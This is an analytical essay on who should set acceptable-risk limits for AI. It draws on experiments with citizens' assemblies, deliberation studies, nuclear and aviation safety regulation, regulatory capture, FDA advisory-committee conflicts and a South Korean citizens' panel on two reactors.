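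Even a well-designed survey of bystanders could shift responsibility onto them. *A decade of natalizumab and PML* argues that American regulators, by requiring more monitoring and patient information, in effect transferred the drug's growing risk to doctors and patients. Those patients could at least talk to a neurologist and stop treatment, whereas a bystander who ticks "1 in 10,000" on a questionnaire cannot consult an equivalent expert or opt out of the risk. A company should therefore not treat the answer as consent.

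## Experiments on deliberation and on who is accepted as decider

People who never consented to a risk limit may still accept it if they think the right body chose it. Political scientists test this perceived legitimacy by describing an invented decision, randomly varying who makes it, and asking people how fair it was and whether they would accept it. Other researchers study the deciders, comparing their opinions before and after they hear evidence and discuss it. Most of this work concerns citizens' assemblies, often called "minipublics".

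### Accepting an unwelcome decision

In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) studied only how people react to decisions they disagree with, because people who get the outcome they want rarely complain about the procedure. They told 1,309 Irish adults about a plan to pay everyone a basic income of €200 a week and asked whether they supported it. Each participant then read a story in which the final decision went against their view. A third of the stories had no citizens' assembly, a third had an assembly that sided with the participant, and a third had one that sided against them. Half of the stories ended with a vote in parliament and half with a referendum.

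The table gives average ratings from 0 to 10, calculated from the regression results that Germann and colleagues reported.

| Who decided against the participant | Fairness of the process | Willingness to accept the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, with no assembly | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Parliament, overruling an assembly | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Parliament, following an assembly | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Referendum, with no assembly | 6.3 | 6.8 |
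| Referendum, overruling an assembly | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Referendum, following an assembly | 6.9 | 7.1 |

On average, people on the losing side leaned slightly towards accepting the decision even when parliament decided alone. An assembly raised acceptance by 0.8 points if parliament followed its advice, and by almost nothing if parliament overruled it. A referendum without an assembly raised acceptance by 1.3 points. Germann and colleagues suggest this may be because people think it fairer to give every citizen a voice than to give one to a few people chosen by lot.

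The assembly affected willingness to accept the decision only among people who had little trust in politicians.

Two details limit what we can conclude about AI. First, 71% of participants supported the basic income, so for most of them losing meant that nothing changed, whereas someone who loses an argument over releasing a dangerous model has to live with a new risk. Second, only about 40% of participants could recall exactly who had decided and what the outcome was. The results were similar among those who could, but voters who hear about a real assembly in passing may notice even less.

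### Ignoring an assembly's advice

Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, found that asking citizens for advice and then ignoring it was worse than not asking. They showed 3,102 people in Flanders, Belgium, invented newspaper articles about how the regional government would spend an extra €10 million on transport. In some versions, an assembly of 50 randomly chosen citizens recommended two measures, and the government adopted both, one or neither. In the others, the government decided without an assembly.

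The Irish scale had a range of ten points and the Belgian scale a range of six, so the table shows each effect as a share of its scale's range. Each effect is measured relative to a decision made without an assembly.

| Effect of the assembly | Ireland | Belgium |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness, if its advice prevails | +9.6% | +10.7% |
| Acceptance, if its advice prevails | +5.8% | +7.5% |
| Fairness, if its advice is rejected | +4.5% | −10.7% |
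| Acceptance, if its advice is rejected | +1.4% (could be chance) | −8.8% |

The experiments had closely matching results when an assembly's proposals were adopted, but not when they were rejected. In the Belgian experiment, the hypothetical government replaced the citizens' ideas with its own, which may seem more insulting than voting down a single proposal. Irish participants may also have been used to seeing politicians reject some of an assembly's recommendations. We can't tell from either experiment which explanation is right.

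Van Dijk and Lefevere also checked whether their results held for people who disliked the government's measures. These people still thought the process was fairer when the government had followed the assembly, but among those who disliked the measures most, the gain in acceptance was too small to distinguish from chance. An assembly may therefore persuade opponents of a limit that the procedure was fair, but not that they should accept the limit.

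Adopting only one of the two recommendations also lowered support slightly compared with having no assembly. This analysis was exploratory, but the result matters because governments often adopt only part of what an assembly recommends. People might react differently to a partial concession on a numerical limit. If an assembly wanted a limit of 1 in a million a year and a regulator chose 1 in 100,000, people might see that as a reasonable compromise or as a snub, and neither experiment tested this.

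Van Dijk and Lefevere describe an older experiment in which John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse (2008) had a decision maker split $20 in real money with each participant, always keeping $17. Participants who had been able to speak beforehand thought the decision maker less fair, and were less satisfied, than those who had not. An AI company that consults the public about a risk limit and then chooses the limit that suits it best would be in much the same position, so consultation could reduce its legitimacy in the eyes of the people it consulted.

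### Advice or binding power

People don't seem to want the assembly to have the final say either, even though that would prevent anyone from ignoring it. Goldberg and Bächtiger (2022), in *Catching the ‘Deliberative Wave’?*, asked 2,039 German residents to choose between pairs of invented assemblies that differed in nine ways, including size, topic and power. Respondents first watched a short video about assemblies and read arguments for and against their main features. They were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to support an assembly if its decisions were binding rather than advisory.

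The outcome had a larger effect. Respondents were about 6.5 points more likely to support an assembly that reached the conclusion they favoured. Respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's study also cared more about what the rules prioritised than about who was in charge. People who object to a limit may therefore object to whoever set it, even if a government chooses the procedure carefully.

Respondents in Germany also preferred large assemblies, random selection, clear majorities and a mix of citizens and politicians. They were less keen on assemblies about cryptocurrency, a highly technical topic, than on assemblies about climate measures or foreign aid. Goldberg and Bächtiger suggest that people may doubt whether their fellow citizens are qualified to discuss it. They had expected technical topics to attract more support, and offered this explanation only after seeing the result. If this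 explanation is right, an assembly on AI would look more legitimate if it chose how much risk is acceptable and left the risk estimates to specialists.

People who were dissatisfied with politics were mostly indifferent to whether an assembly's decisions were binding, although some reformers expect them to support citizen power enthusiastically.

These findings suggest that people are wary of binding assemblies but may resent a government that ignores an advisory one. A regulator could compromise by promising in advance to adopt the assembly's limit unless it publishes its reasons for choosing another. Van Dijk and Lefevere recommended studying whether giving reasons would reduce the resentment, which is still an open question.

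Már and Gastil (2021) found that specific information about an assembly's design did not make it seem more legitimate. One of their results suggests that people trusted an assembly less when they knew it had heard balanced testimony from partisans. The assemblies still improved voters' knowledge and influenced their opinions, largely regardless of whether the voters trusted them.

None of these experiments let experts make the final decision. The closest was a version of the Belgian story in which the government consulted experts and interest groups before deciding. People thought the process was fairer, and were more willing to accept the result, when the government followed an assembly instead. But politicians made the final choice in both versions, so we cannot tell how people would react to a limit set by an independent expert panel, the option Americans trusted most in Navigator's poll.

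### A weekend of argument in Dallas

Deciders whom the public accepts can still decide badly, so it also matters whether deliberation improves people's judgement. An experiment called America in One Room brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants read balanced briefings, met in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. They privately rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the weekend. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions at about the same times without taking part in the discussions.

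Republicans and Democrats started far apart on 26 of the proposals, and by the end their average positions had moved closer on 22 of them. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, while Democratic support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 82% to 59%. Democratic support for a government-funded bond for every newborn fell from 62% to 21%, and Fishkin and colleagues report that Democrats worried about the cost of some of these proposals. Reconsidering a popular policy because of its cost is similar to setting a risk limit, which also requires weighing a benefit against a harm.

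Democrats also felt warmer toward Republicans, rating them 13.1 points higher than before on a scale from 0 to 100. Democrats in the control group rated Republicans 0.7 points lower, so the effect was 13.8 points. Republicans' feelings about Democrats warmed by a similar amount.

People who start at 0 or 10 can only move inward, so they would appear to become more moderate even if they answered at random the second time. The control group also accounts for this effect, and the most extreme participants moderated significantly more than similar people in the control group on all 26 proposals. The comparison is still imperfect because participants had to be willing to spend a weekend discussing politics, while the control group only had to fill in questionnaires.

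The experiment is good evidence that opponents can listen to each other and change their minds, but weaker evidence that they end up with wiser opinions. Both parties could converge on a bad policy, and political proposals of this kind have no agreed correct answer to check them against.

Some of the effects of deliberation faded, but *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, still found significant differences in voting intention between participants and the control group about a year later. An assembly that chooses a limit once can do so even if its members' opinions later change, though it could then lose their support.

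### Why groups in Colorado became more extreme

Discussion had the opposite effect in an experiment that David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie ran in Colorado in 2005. They recruited about 60 people from Boulder, a liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one, and divided them into small groups by city. The groups discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and participants recorded their opinions privately before and after. The Boulder groups became more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative, and disagreement within the groups shrank.

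Sunstein gives two explanations for this effect, which he calls group polarisation. Members of a like-minded group mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour, and they shift their opinions to match those of the people around them. Both processes could affect an AI company's safety committee, since its members share an employer and often a view of the technology. They could also affect an assembly of volunteers who all signed up because they feared AI.

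The organisers of America in One Room assigned people to groups at random so that members would hear opposing views. Advisers with different opinions checked the briefings, and moderators made sure that the groups covered arguments on both sides. The organisers held no votes and kept the final questionnaires confidential to reduce pressure to conform. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group.

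The package of safeguards seems to work, but it's hard to say which parts matter, because the Dallas and Colorado experiments also differed in length, topics and participants. A Finnish experiment by Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä (2015) comes closer to separating them. They put people into mixed or like-minded groups to discuss immigration. Both kinds of group had moderators, discussion rules and background information. Opponents of immigration became more tolerant even in like-minded groups, which suggests that good rules can make up for a lack of diversity, at least on that topic. Mixed groups are still the safer choice for an assembly on AI, because a one-sided group may never raise some of the dangers or benefits.

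The ban on voting is harder to copy, because an assembly that sets a limit must eventually choose a number, while participants in Dallas never had to agree on anything. The assembly could use a secret ballot, which would reduce the pressure to conform but not stop members from bargaining beforehand.

### Measuring whether preferences follow from reasons

Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, tried to measure the quality of a group's reasoning without judging its conclusions. Their idea was that people who agree about the reasons should also agree about what to do, and people who disagree about the reasons should disagree about what to do by a similar amount. They turned this into a score, the deliberative reason index, as follows:

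1. Each participant sorts roughly 20 to 40 statements about the issue, covering both facts and values, from "most agree" to "most disagree".
2. Each participant ranks a short list of policy options, usually fewer than ten.
3. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate one correlation between their responses to the statements (r) and another between their rankings of the options (p). A correlation of 1 means that the two people gave identical answers, and −1 means opposite ones.
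4. They plot r against p and measure how far the pair lies from the line where the two are equal. This distance is |r − p| ÷ √2.
5. They combine the distances for all the pairs that include a given person into a score for that person, with smaller distances giving higher scores. They then combine everyone's scores into a score for the group. A pattern that looks random scores about 0, and most groups fall between 0 and 1.

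Suppose three members of an assembly rank five options for a new AI model, ranging from full release to deletion. The numbers are invented.

| Pair | Agreement on reasons (r) | Agreement on options (p) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| Ana and Cleo | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| Ben and Cleo | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.57 |

Ana and Cleo agree about very little, but they disagree about the options as much as they disagree about the reasons, so they count as consistent. Ben and Cleo share many reasons but prefer different options, perhaps because one of them has overlooked something or is following a political slogan. The average distance is 0.07 for Ana and 0.32 for each of the others, so Ana has the highest individual score.

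In a citizens' jury in Australia, 12 people (66 pairs) considered what to do with a road through the Daintree rainforest. Their score rose from −0.07 before deliberation to 0.49 afterwards. It was low at first because political campaigning had divided people who agreed about much of the substance.

Scores rose in 16 of the 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues analysed, and taking part raised the score by about 0.11 on average. In a Swedish study, scores improved substantially in both deliberating groups but not in the control group, which only filled in the questionnaires. Information alone may explain some of the improvement, and Niemeyer and colleagues found its effect hard to separate from that of discussion.

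The activities at the start of a forum made the biggest difference. Groups did best when members worked out their own rules for discussion instead of receiving them from the organisers. This mattered most for complex issues, which Niemeyer and colleagues defined by technical content, geographical scale and the breadth of the question. AI risk is unavoidably technical and international, but organisers can narrow the question. "What yearly chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people is acceptable?" should be easier to reason about than "How should we govern AI?"

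The index measures consistency, so a group can score well and still be wrong. If a briefing convinced everyone that a dangerous model was harmless and they all voted to release it, their score could be excellent. Shared evidence creates the same problem for Condorcet's theorem. A score can also rise for reasons largely unrelated to better thinking. In one forum on climate change, some of the strongest sceptics left once they realised that they would not prevail, and the group's score improved. An assembly on AI that lost its most worried members, or its most enthusiastic ones, might look more reasonable even though it had become less representative.

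### Stakes, probabilities and deadlines

Participants in the survey experiments had nothing to lose, because the parliaments and assemblies in the stories were invented. Niemeyer and colleagues found signs that, on very complex issues, forums with more direct influence on policy tended to reason less well, perhaps because members began to manoeuvre for the result they wanted. The difference was statistically clear only between the forums with the most and the least influence, so the finding is tentative. It still suggests that organisers should put extra effort into preparing an assembly with real power over a threshold.

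The experimenters also did not ask participants to choose an acceptable probability of disaster, so the results do not show whether deliberation corrects the neglect of small probabilities that Sunstein described. Researchers could test this by asking some groups about a release with a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing 1,000 people, and other groups about an otherwise identical release with a 1-in-a-million yearly chance. If people neglect probability, the two releases should get about the same support at first, and if deliberation helps, support for the riskier one should fall relative to the other by the end. Researchers could also show the groups a range of expert estimates and see whether members ask who bears the burden of proof.

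These studies also don't show how laypeople would perform in an emergency, with only an hour to decide. America in One Room lasted from Thursday afternoon to Sunday lunchtime, after organisers had recruited a national sample and prepared the briefings. A few well-planned days may be enough for a narrow question, since longer forums did not score better in the analysis by Niemeyer and colleagues.

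## How regulators and expert committees have handled numerical limits

Regulators began proposing acceptable probabilities of disaster more than fifty years ago, usually with expert advice and only occasionally with public input. These numbers have influenced how engineers design reactors and aircraft, but have rarely led anyone to shut down a reactor or ground an aircraft.

### The American nuclear safety goals

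In August 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two numerical objectives for nuclear power plants. For people living within a mile of a plant, the average risk of sudden death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of sudden death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of their cancer risk from all other causes.

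In the industry guidance that the NRC endorses for new reactor designs, these objectives become yearly risks of 1 in 2 million for sudden death and 1 in 500,000 for cancer. If about 1 American in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, 0.1% of that risk is 1 in 2 million.

The 0.1% figure came from judgement. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, regulators had no way to calculate a reactor's overall risk until 1975. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, two inquiries asked the NRC to explain how safe it wanted reactors to be. Its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, drafted a trial set of limits in 1980, and industry bodies offered their own. One came from Chauncey Starr, who had earlier proposed inferring acceptable risk from people's behaviour and by then worked for the electricity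 industry's research institute.

| Limit on a nearby person's yearly risk of death | Risk |
|---|---|
| Starr's upper bound (1981) | 1 in 10,000 |
| Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group (1981) | 1 in 100,000 |
| NRC objective for cancer (1986) | About 1 in 500,000 |
| NRC objective for sudden death (1986) | About 1 in 2 million |

The NRC chose much stricter numbers than the industry group had suggested, though the comparison is rough because the group's limit applied to the most exposed person and the NRC's apply to an average neighbour. The NRC reasoned that a 0.1% increase was low enough for people living near a plant to have no special concern, and added that a larger increase would not necessarily be significant.

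The public had a modest part in this. In 1981 the NRC held two workshops for people from industry, universities and public interest groups. It invited comments on a draft in 1982, then tested a revised version in a two-year trial. The 0.1% figure was already in the draft and stayed the same throughout. The NRC history does not describe any survey of the neighbours whose concern the figure was supposed to prevent.

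The consultation led the NRC to average the cancer risk over everyone within ten miles of a plant, instead of the 50 it first proposed. This made the test stricter because people close to a plant face more of the risk. But the advisory committee pointed out that the objective still ignored how many people lived there. A cancer risk of 1 in 500,000 means an average of 0.02 deaths a year among 10,000 neighbours and 2 a year among a million, and the NRC's objective permits both.

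The objectives also cover only deaths. NRC staff noted that Chernobyl had shown how much harm land contamination can do, but in 2000 they advised against setting a numerical goal for contamination because the predictions were too uncertain. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the commission again decided against a separate policy on property damage. Fukushima drove more than 100,000 people from their homes while radiation killed very few, so a limit on deaths would not have covered most of the harm.

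### What the NRC does with its goals

The NRC uses the goals mainly to judge its own rules, not to decide whether a particular plant may run. In 1990 it reported that a sample of plants already did better than the objectives required, and it ruled out using them as licensing standards because the risk calculations were too uncertain. The goals also limit what the NRC can require of plants. If staff want plants to make an improvement beyond what the law's standard of "adequate protection" requires, they must show that it would increase safety substantially and justify its cost. They start by estimating how far it would reduce the chance of core damage, for which the benchmark is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year.

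The NRC has usually halted reactors on more concrete evidence than a risk estimate. In March 1987, it learned that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty, and it ordered the plant to shut down without needing to calculate a probability.

Risk calculations helped delay a shutdown of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks. The owner argued that the risk of waiting was small, and the NRC let the reactor run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had made its decision largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

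The NRC has not revised its safety goals since 1986, but it has loosened their role for new designs. Under optional rules for advanced reactors, applicants may propose their own measures of risk. Replying to comments on those rules, the NRC (2026) wrote that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough". The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that the final version also changed a proposal about health objectives.

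The same replies show how little a comment period can achieve. The NRC received 152 submissions, more than a third of them from two people. Designers use a radiation dose of 25 rem as a reference for accidents, and one commenter wanted to lower it to 10 rem, citing the danger to pregnant women and children. The NRC kept the figure, answering that it was a design tool rather than an acceptable dose.

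In July 2026, the NRC also proposed to drop the requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" while leaving its exposure limits in place, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). The change would remove the only legal reason for a plant already under the limit to reduce exposure further. Britain's system relies mostly on the equivalent duty.

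### Britain's tolerability framework

Britain's numerical limits came out of a public inquiry into whether to build a nuclear power station at Sizewell. The inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, found that the public had too little information to understand how officials regulated nuclear safety. He asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, to publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992 after public comments and a second inquiry, at Hinkley Point.

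The framework has two limits on a person's yearly risk of death, with a wide band between them.

| | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

For new nuclear stations, HSE chose a stricter upper benchmark for the public of 1 in 100,000.

HSE took these numbers from risks that people already ran. The most endangered workers in industries such as mining ran a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000. HSE made the limit for the public ten times stricter, at 1 in 10,000, because the public does not choose industrial risks and is not paid to take them. That limit was also close to the average person's risk of dying on the roads. One in a million was about the risk of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home, which hardly anyone worries about.

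This is Starr's method, and it has the same weakness. Miners ran a 1-in-1,000 risk, but that did not show that they found it acceptable. HSE partly met this objection by distinguishing "tolerable" from "acceptable". It defined tolerating a risk as living with it for the sake of a benefit while expecting somebody to keep reducing it.

Between the limits, a company must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 court ruling, this has meant taking every precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a precaution would prevent one death over a plant's lifetime, and officials value that at £2 million. The company would have to spend £3 million on it, because that is only somewhat more than the benefit, but probably not £30 million. Much of the framework's value comes from placing the burden of proof on the company. HSE later acknowledged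 that the upper limits seldom stop anything, because most British industries operate well below them.

HSE wrote that the final judgement on whether a risk is tolerable belongs to the people exposed to it, and not just to experts. But it accepted that once society regulates a risk, the decision passes from those individuals to public debate, Parliament and the law. It named officials, scientists and a company chairman as the people who drafted the document. Outsiders had some influence through the inquiry, where objectors could question the regulator's witnesses in public.

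*Reducing risks, protecting people*, which HSE published in 2001 after receiving more than 150 mostly favourable responses to a draft, extended the approach to other industries. It also added a limit for large accidents, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its yearly probability is above 1 in 5,000. HSE derived this limit from the risk the government had been prepared to tolerate around the refineries and gas stores at Canvey Island, on the Thames.

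British ministers now want more control over how tolerable risk is defined. A review of British nuclear regulation recommended that the government, instead of individual regulators, set the national standard, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. In March 2026, ministers told Parliament that an independent expert panel would examine how the nuclear sector applies the framework. The panel was due to report by June, and the government also plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. Elected politicians have a better claim than officials to choose such a standard. But this review began from the complaint that regulators were too cautious, and ministers who want power stations built quickly have a reason to prefer a looser standard.

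### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines to remind pilots how to respond, then calculated the risk of leaving the software unchanged.

In early December, the FAA estimated that there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It expected the fleet to grow to about 4,800 aircraft and fly for roughly 45 years. Spread evenly, that is 15 ÷ (4,800 × 45), or about 0.00007 crashes per aircraft per year. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, the rate is about 23 crashes per billion flight-hours, compared with a design standard of one catastrophic failure per billion. The FAA nevertheless let the aircraft fly while Boeing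 rewrote the software, because it thought the warning to pilots made the risk tolerable for a few months.

A second 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. About 350 of the aircraft had been in service between the crashes. At the rate implied by the FAA's figures, the chance of another crash in those roughly four months was only about 1%. The FAA may have been unlucky, but it is far more likely that its estimate was much too low.

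The error began with Boeing, which rated an MCAS malfunction as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would recognise it and react within seconds. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. Boeing also made the system about four times as powerful late in development, and key FAA certification engineers later said they had not known. The FAA lacks the staff to do all the certification itself, so it lets Boeing employees do much of it on the agency's behalf. In a 2016 internal survey cited in the House report, 39% of respondents who did this work said they had perceived undue pressure.

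China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second crash, and European regulators followed a day later. The FAA said on 12 March 2019 that it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, then grounded it on 13 March, after new evidence linked the two crashes. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States.

A stricter numerical limit would not have prevented the failures in the 737 MAX case. The risk estimate was the first of the decision's five parts to fail. The limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours was strict enough, but MCAS did not have to meet it because of a wrong assumption about pilots. The burden of proof was then reversed. Boeing was supposed to show that the aircraft was safe before selling it, but after 189 people had died, the FAA waited for proof that it was dangerous. The FAA had the power to order the halt, but it was the last to do so.

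Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of delegated work in 2020, but delegation continues. In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates that clear individual aircraft to fly.

### Why regulators can drift towards industry

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. They can do this because a company usually has much more at stake in a rule than any one citizen does. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $100 million each and be worth $5 to each of 300 million people. Its benefits are three times its costs, but each company has $100 million at stake and no citizen has reason to spend more than $5 fighting for it, so officials will hear mostly from the companies.

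One of Stigler's tests examined the maximum weight that American states allowed for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be higher in states where farmers, who relied on trucks, owned more of them, and lower where trucks competed more directly with the railways. Engineering mattered too, since states with better roads allowed more weight.

Later scholars warn against alleging regulatory capture without enough evidence. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss ask critics to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry worked to cause the shift. The nuclear safety goals do not meet this test for capture, since the NRC rejected the industry's looser numbers. Davis-Besse comes closer, and so does the 737 MAX, where the regulator depended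 on the company for its facts. In both cases the published limit stayed strict, but the estimate or the timing of the halt favoured the company. Influencing these is easier than loosening a limit, because outsiders rarely see the calculation.

### When advisers have financial ties

Independent experts could provide a check, but many also work for industry. The largest test of whether this matters comes from the FDA, which asks committees of outside specialists to vote on drugs. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter compared the votes of members with and without declared interests in the companies concerned, using 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011.

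| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the company, compared with a member who has none |
|---|---|
| Only to the company whose drug was under review | 1.49 times |
| To that company and to its competitors | 1.16 times (could be chance) |
| A seat on that company's advisory board, and no competitor's | 4.97 times |

If an unconflicted member has a 50% chance of voting for the drug, a member with 1.49 times the odds has a 60% chance, and one with 4.97 times the odds has an 83% chance. On a committee of 11 where every member has a 50% chance, replacing one unconflicted member with someone from the company's advisory board raises the chance of a favourable majority from 50% to about 58%.

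Pham-Kanter's data cannot show that money changed anyone's mind, because companies may recruit specialists who already like their products. This hardly matters when choosing a committee, since the votes lean the same way either way. The finding about members with ties to several firms is more surprising, and suggests that barring everyone who has ever consulted for industry might remove expertise without removing much bias.

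Excluding committee members with financial conflicts may have little effect on final decisions. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) found that it would not have reversed the majority vote at any of the FDA meetings they studied, although it would have made the votes less favourable to the drugs. But rules on declaring current interests cannot catch payments made after the vote. In 2018, the journal *Science* found that 40 of the 107 doctors it examined, all of whom had advised on drugs that the FDA then approved, had later received more than $10,000 from the makers or their competitors.

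In 2007, Congress capped the number of exemptions for FDA committee members with conflicts of interest, and in 2012 it removed the cap. In April 2025, the FDA said it would limit the appointment of drug company employees to its committees. That limit would not cover people who consult for drug companies or sit on their advisory boards, the group with the strongest lean in Pham-Kanter's data.

Committees also have less influence when they oppose a drug than when they support one. A 2023 analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* found that the FDA approved 97% of the products its committees favoured between 2010 and 2021, but turned down only 67% of those they opposed. If an AI panel can only advise, its recommendations to halt a system could likewise be followed less often than its recommendations to continue.

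### What these bodies do well

Despite these failures, flying and nuclear power are very safe. After February 2009, nearly 16 years passed before another crash of a US airliner killed more than one person. The nuclear record is also good, though it does not quite meet the American benchmark for core damage. Five reactor cores have melted in about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 4,000 reactor-years, counting Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima. The NRC's goals applied to few of those reactor-years. Numerical limits explain only part of the safety of both industries, alongside inspections, accident investigations and engineers who learned from them.

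A published limit also makes decisions more consistent. HSE can compare a chemical works with a reactor, and a company can predict what the regulator will ask. If they see the data, technical staff who work on the same hazard for decades can find errors that a citizens' assembly that meets for a weekend would miss.

Courts can correct a regulator. In 1987, a federal appeals court struck down a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule because it allowed the agency to weigh costs when deciding what adequate protection required, and the NRC had to rewrite it. Nobody can bring a similar case against an AI company for choosing a lax threshold in its own safety framework unless a law sets a standard for that threshold.

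These are strong reasons for giving a regulator the power to enforce a limit and for employing experts to check a company's estimate, but weaker reasons for letting either choose the limit alone. The NRC's experts had no special knowledge of how much extra risk the neighbours would accept, and the NRC history describes setting such criteria as mainly a social and political task.

### Borrowing the numbers for AI

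Engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor partly because pumps and valves fail often enough for their failures to be counted. If a pump fails once in 1,000 attempts and its backup fails equally often for unrelated reasons, both fail once in a million attempts. This multiplication is harder to justify for AI safeguards, because two monitoring models trained on similar data may miss the same attack. If each model misses one attack in 1,000, but the second misses half of the attacks the first misses, then both miss one attack in 2,000. That is 500 times as often as if their failures were unrelated.

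AI models also change too quickly to build up a safety record. To be 95% confident from experience alone that a yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000, an analyst needs about 30,000 system-years without an accident. The nuclear industry has not accumulated that many in seven decades, and a frontier model may be obsolete within a year.

The risk of deliberate attacks is even harder to quantify. The NRC excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material from its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks. Much of the concern about AI involves people who would use a model to build a weapon or attack a network, and who would change their methods once a safeguard stopped them. Nuclear regulators have no numerical limit for this kind of risk that could be applied to AI.

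Defenders of numerical limits can reply that nuclear regulators did not wait for good data either. The British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed a limit for reactor accidents in 1967. In 1973, American regulatory staff suggested a limit of one in a million per reactor-year for serious accidents, two years before anyone had a method for calculating a reactor's overall risk. When the advisory committee called for numerical goals in 1979, it accepted that many decisions would still depend on engineering judgement and wanted the goals as a yardstick for that judgement.

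The reply is right that a government could decide now what yearly chance of a thousand deaths is too high, which would give researchers something to measure against. But nuclear regulators used their early numbers as benchmarks, and even in 1990, after three decades of commercial reactor operation, the NRC did not trust its calculations enough to base licensing decisions on them. Until AI risk estimates are much better, an order to halt would be easier to justify if it were based on something an inspector can observe, such as a failed security test or an unmonitored training run.

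## Citizens' assemblies asked to stop, continue or set a limit

Governments usually leave risk limits to officials and their advisers, but a few have put similar questions to randomly chosen citizens. A group in South Korea considered whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, one in South Australia considered whether the state should store other countries' nuclear waste, and one in Ireland considered how late in pregnancy abortion should be legal. In England, a council of citizens advised on when the health service should exceed its limit on the cost of a treatment. All these groups weighed benefits against harms using evidence that was new to most members, but none chose an acceptable probability of disaster.

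### Two unfinished reactors in South Korea

Moon Jae-in won the South Korean presidency in 2017 after promising to halt construction of two reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. The work was 28.8% complete and had cost $1.4 billion, according to the case study on Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects. Moon suspended construction in July and asked a panel of citizens whether it should resume or end permanently. World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units* reported that the builder expected the three-month suspension to cost about $88 million.

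A nine-member committee ran the process. The cabinet's task force chose the nine from 17 candidates nominated by academic institutions. The committee surveyed 20,000 people, found 5,981 who were willing to take part, and drew 500 of them at random so that the group matched the public in age, gender and opinion of the reactors. Of those chosen, 471 voted.

Participants had a month to prepare. They received a 70-page sourcebook with a chapter written by each side, and half the copies had the chapters in reverse order. Experts checked the numbers in these chapters but not the other arguments. Participants also watched online lectures and put questions to both sides, then met for three days in October. They had four one-hour discussions in groups of nine or ten. That allowed about six minutes per person per session, and each group also had to agree on its questions for the two sides. Many participants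 complained that they had too little time to talk.

The committee's published surveys show how opinion changed.

| Survey | Finish the reactors | Abandon them | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey, before any briefing | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Start of the three-day meeting | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| End of the meeting | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |

When the committee then made everyone choose a side, 59.5% wanted to finish the reactors and 40.5% to abandon them.

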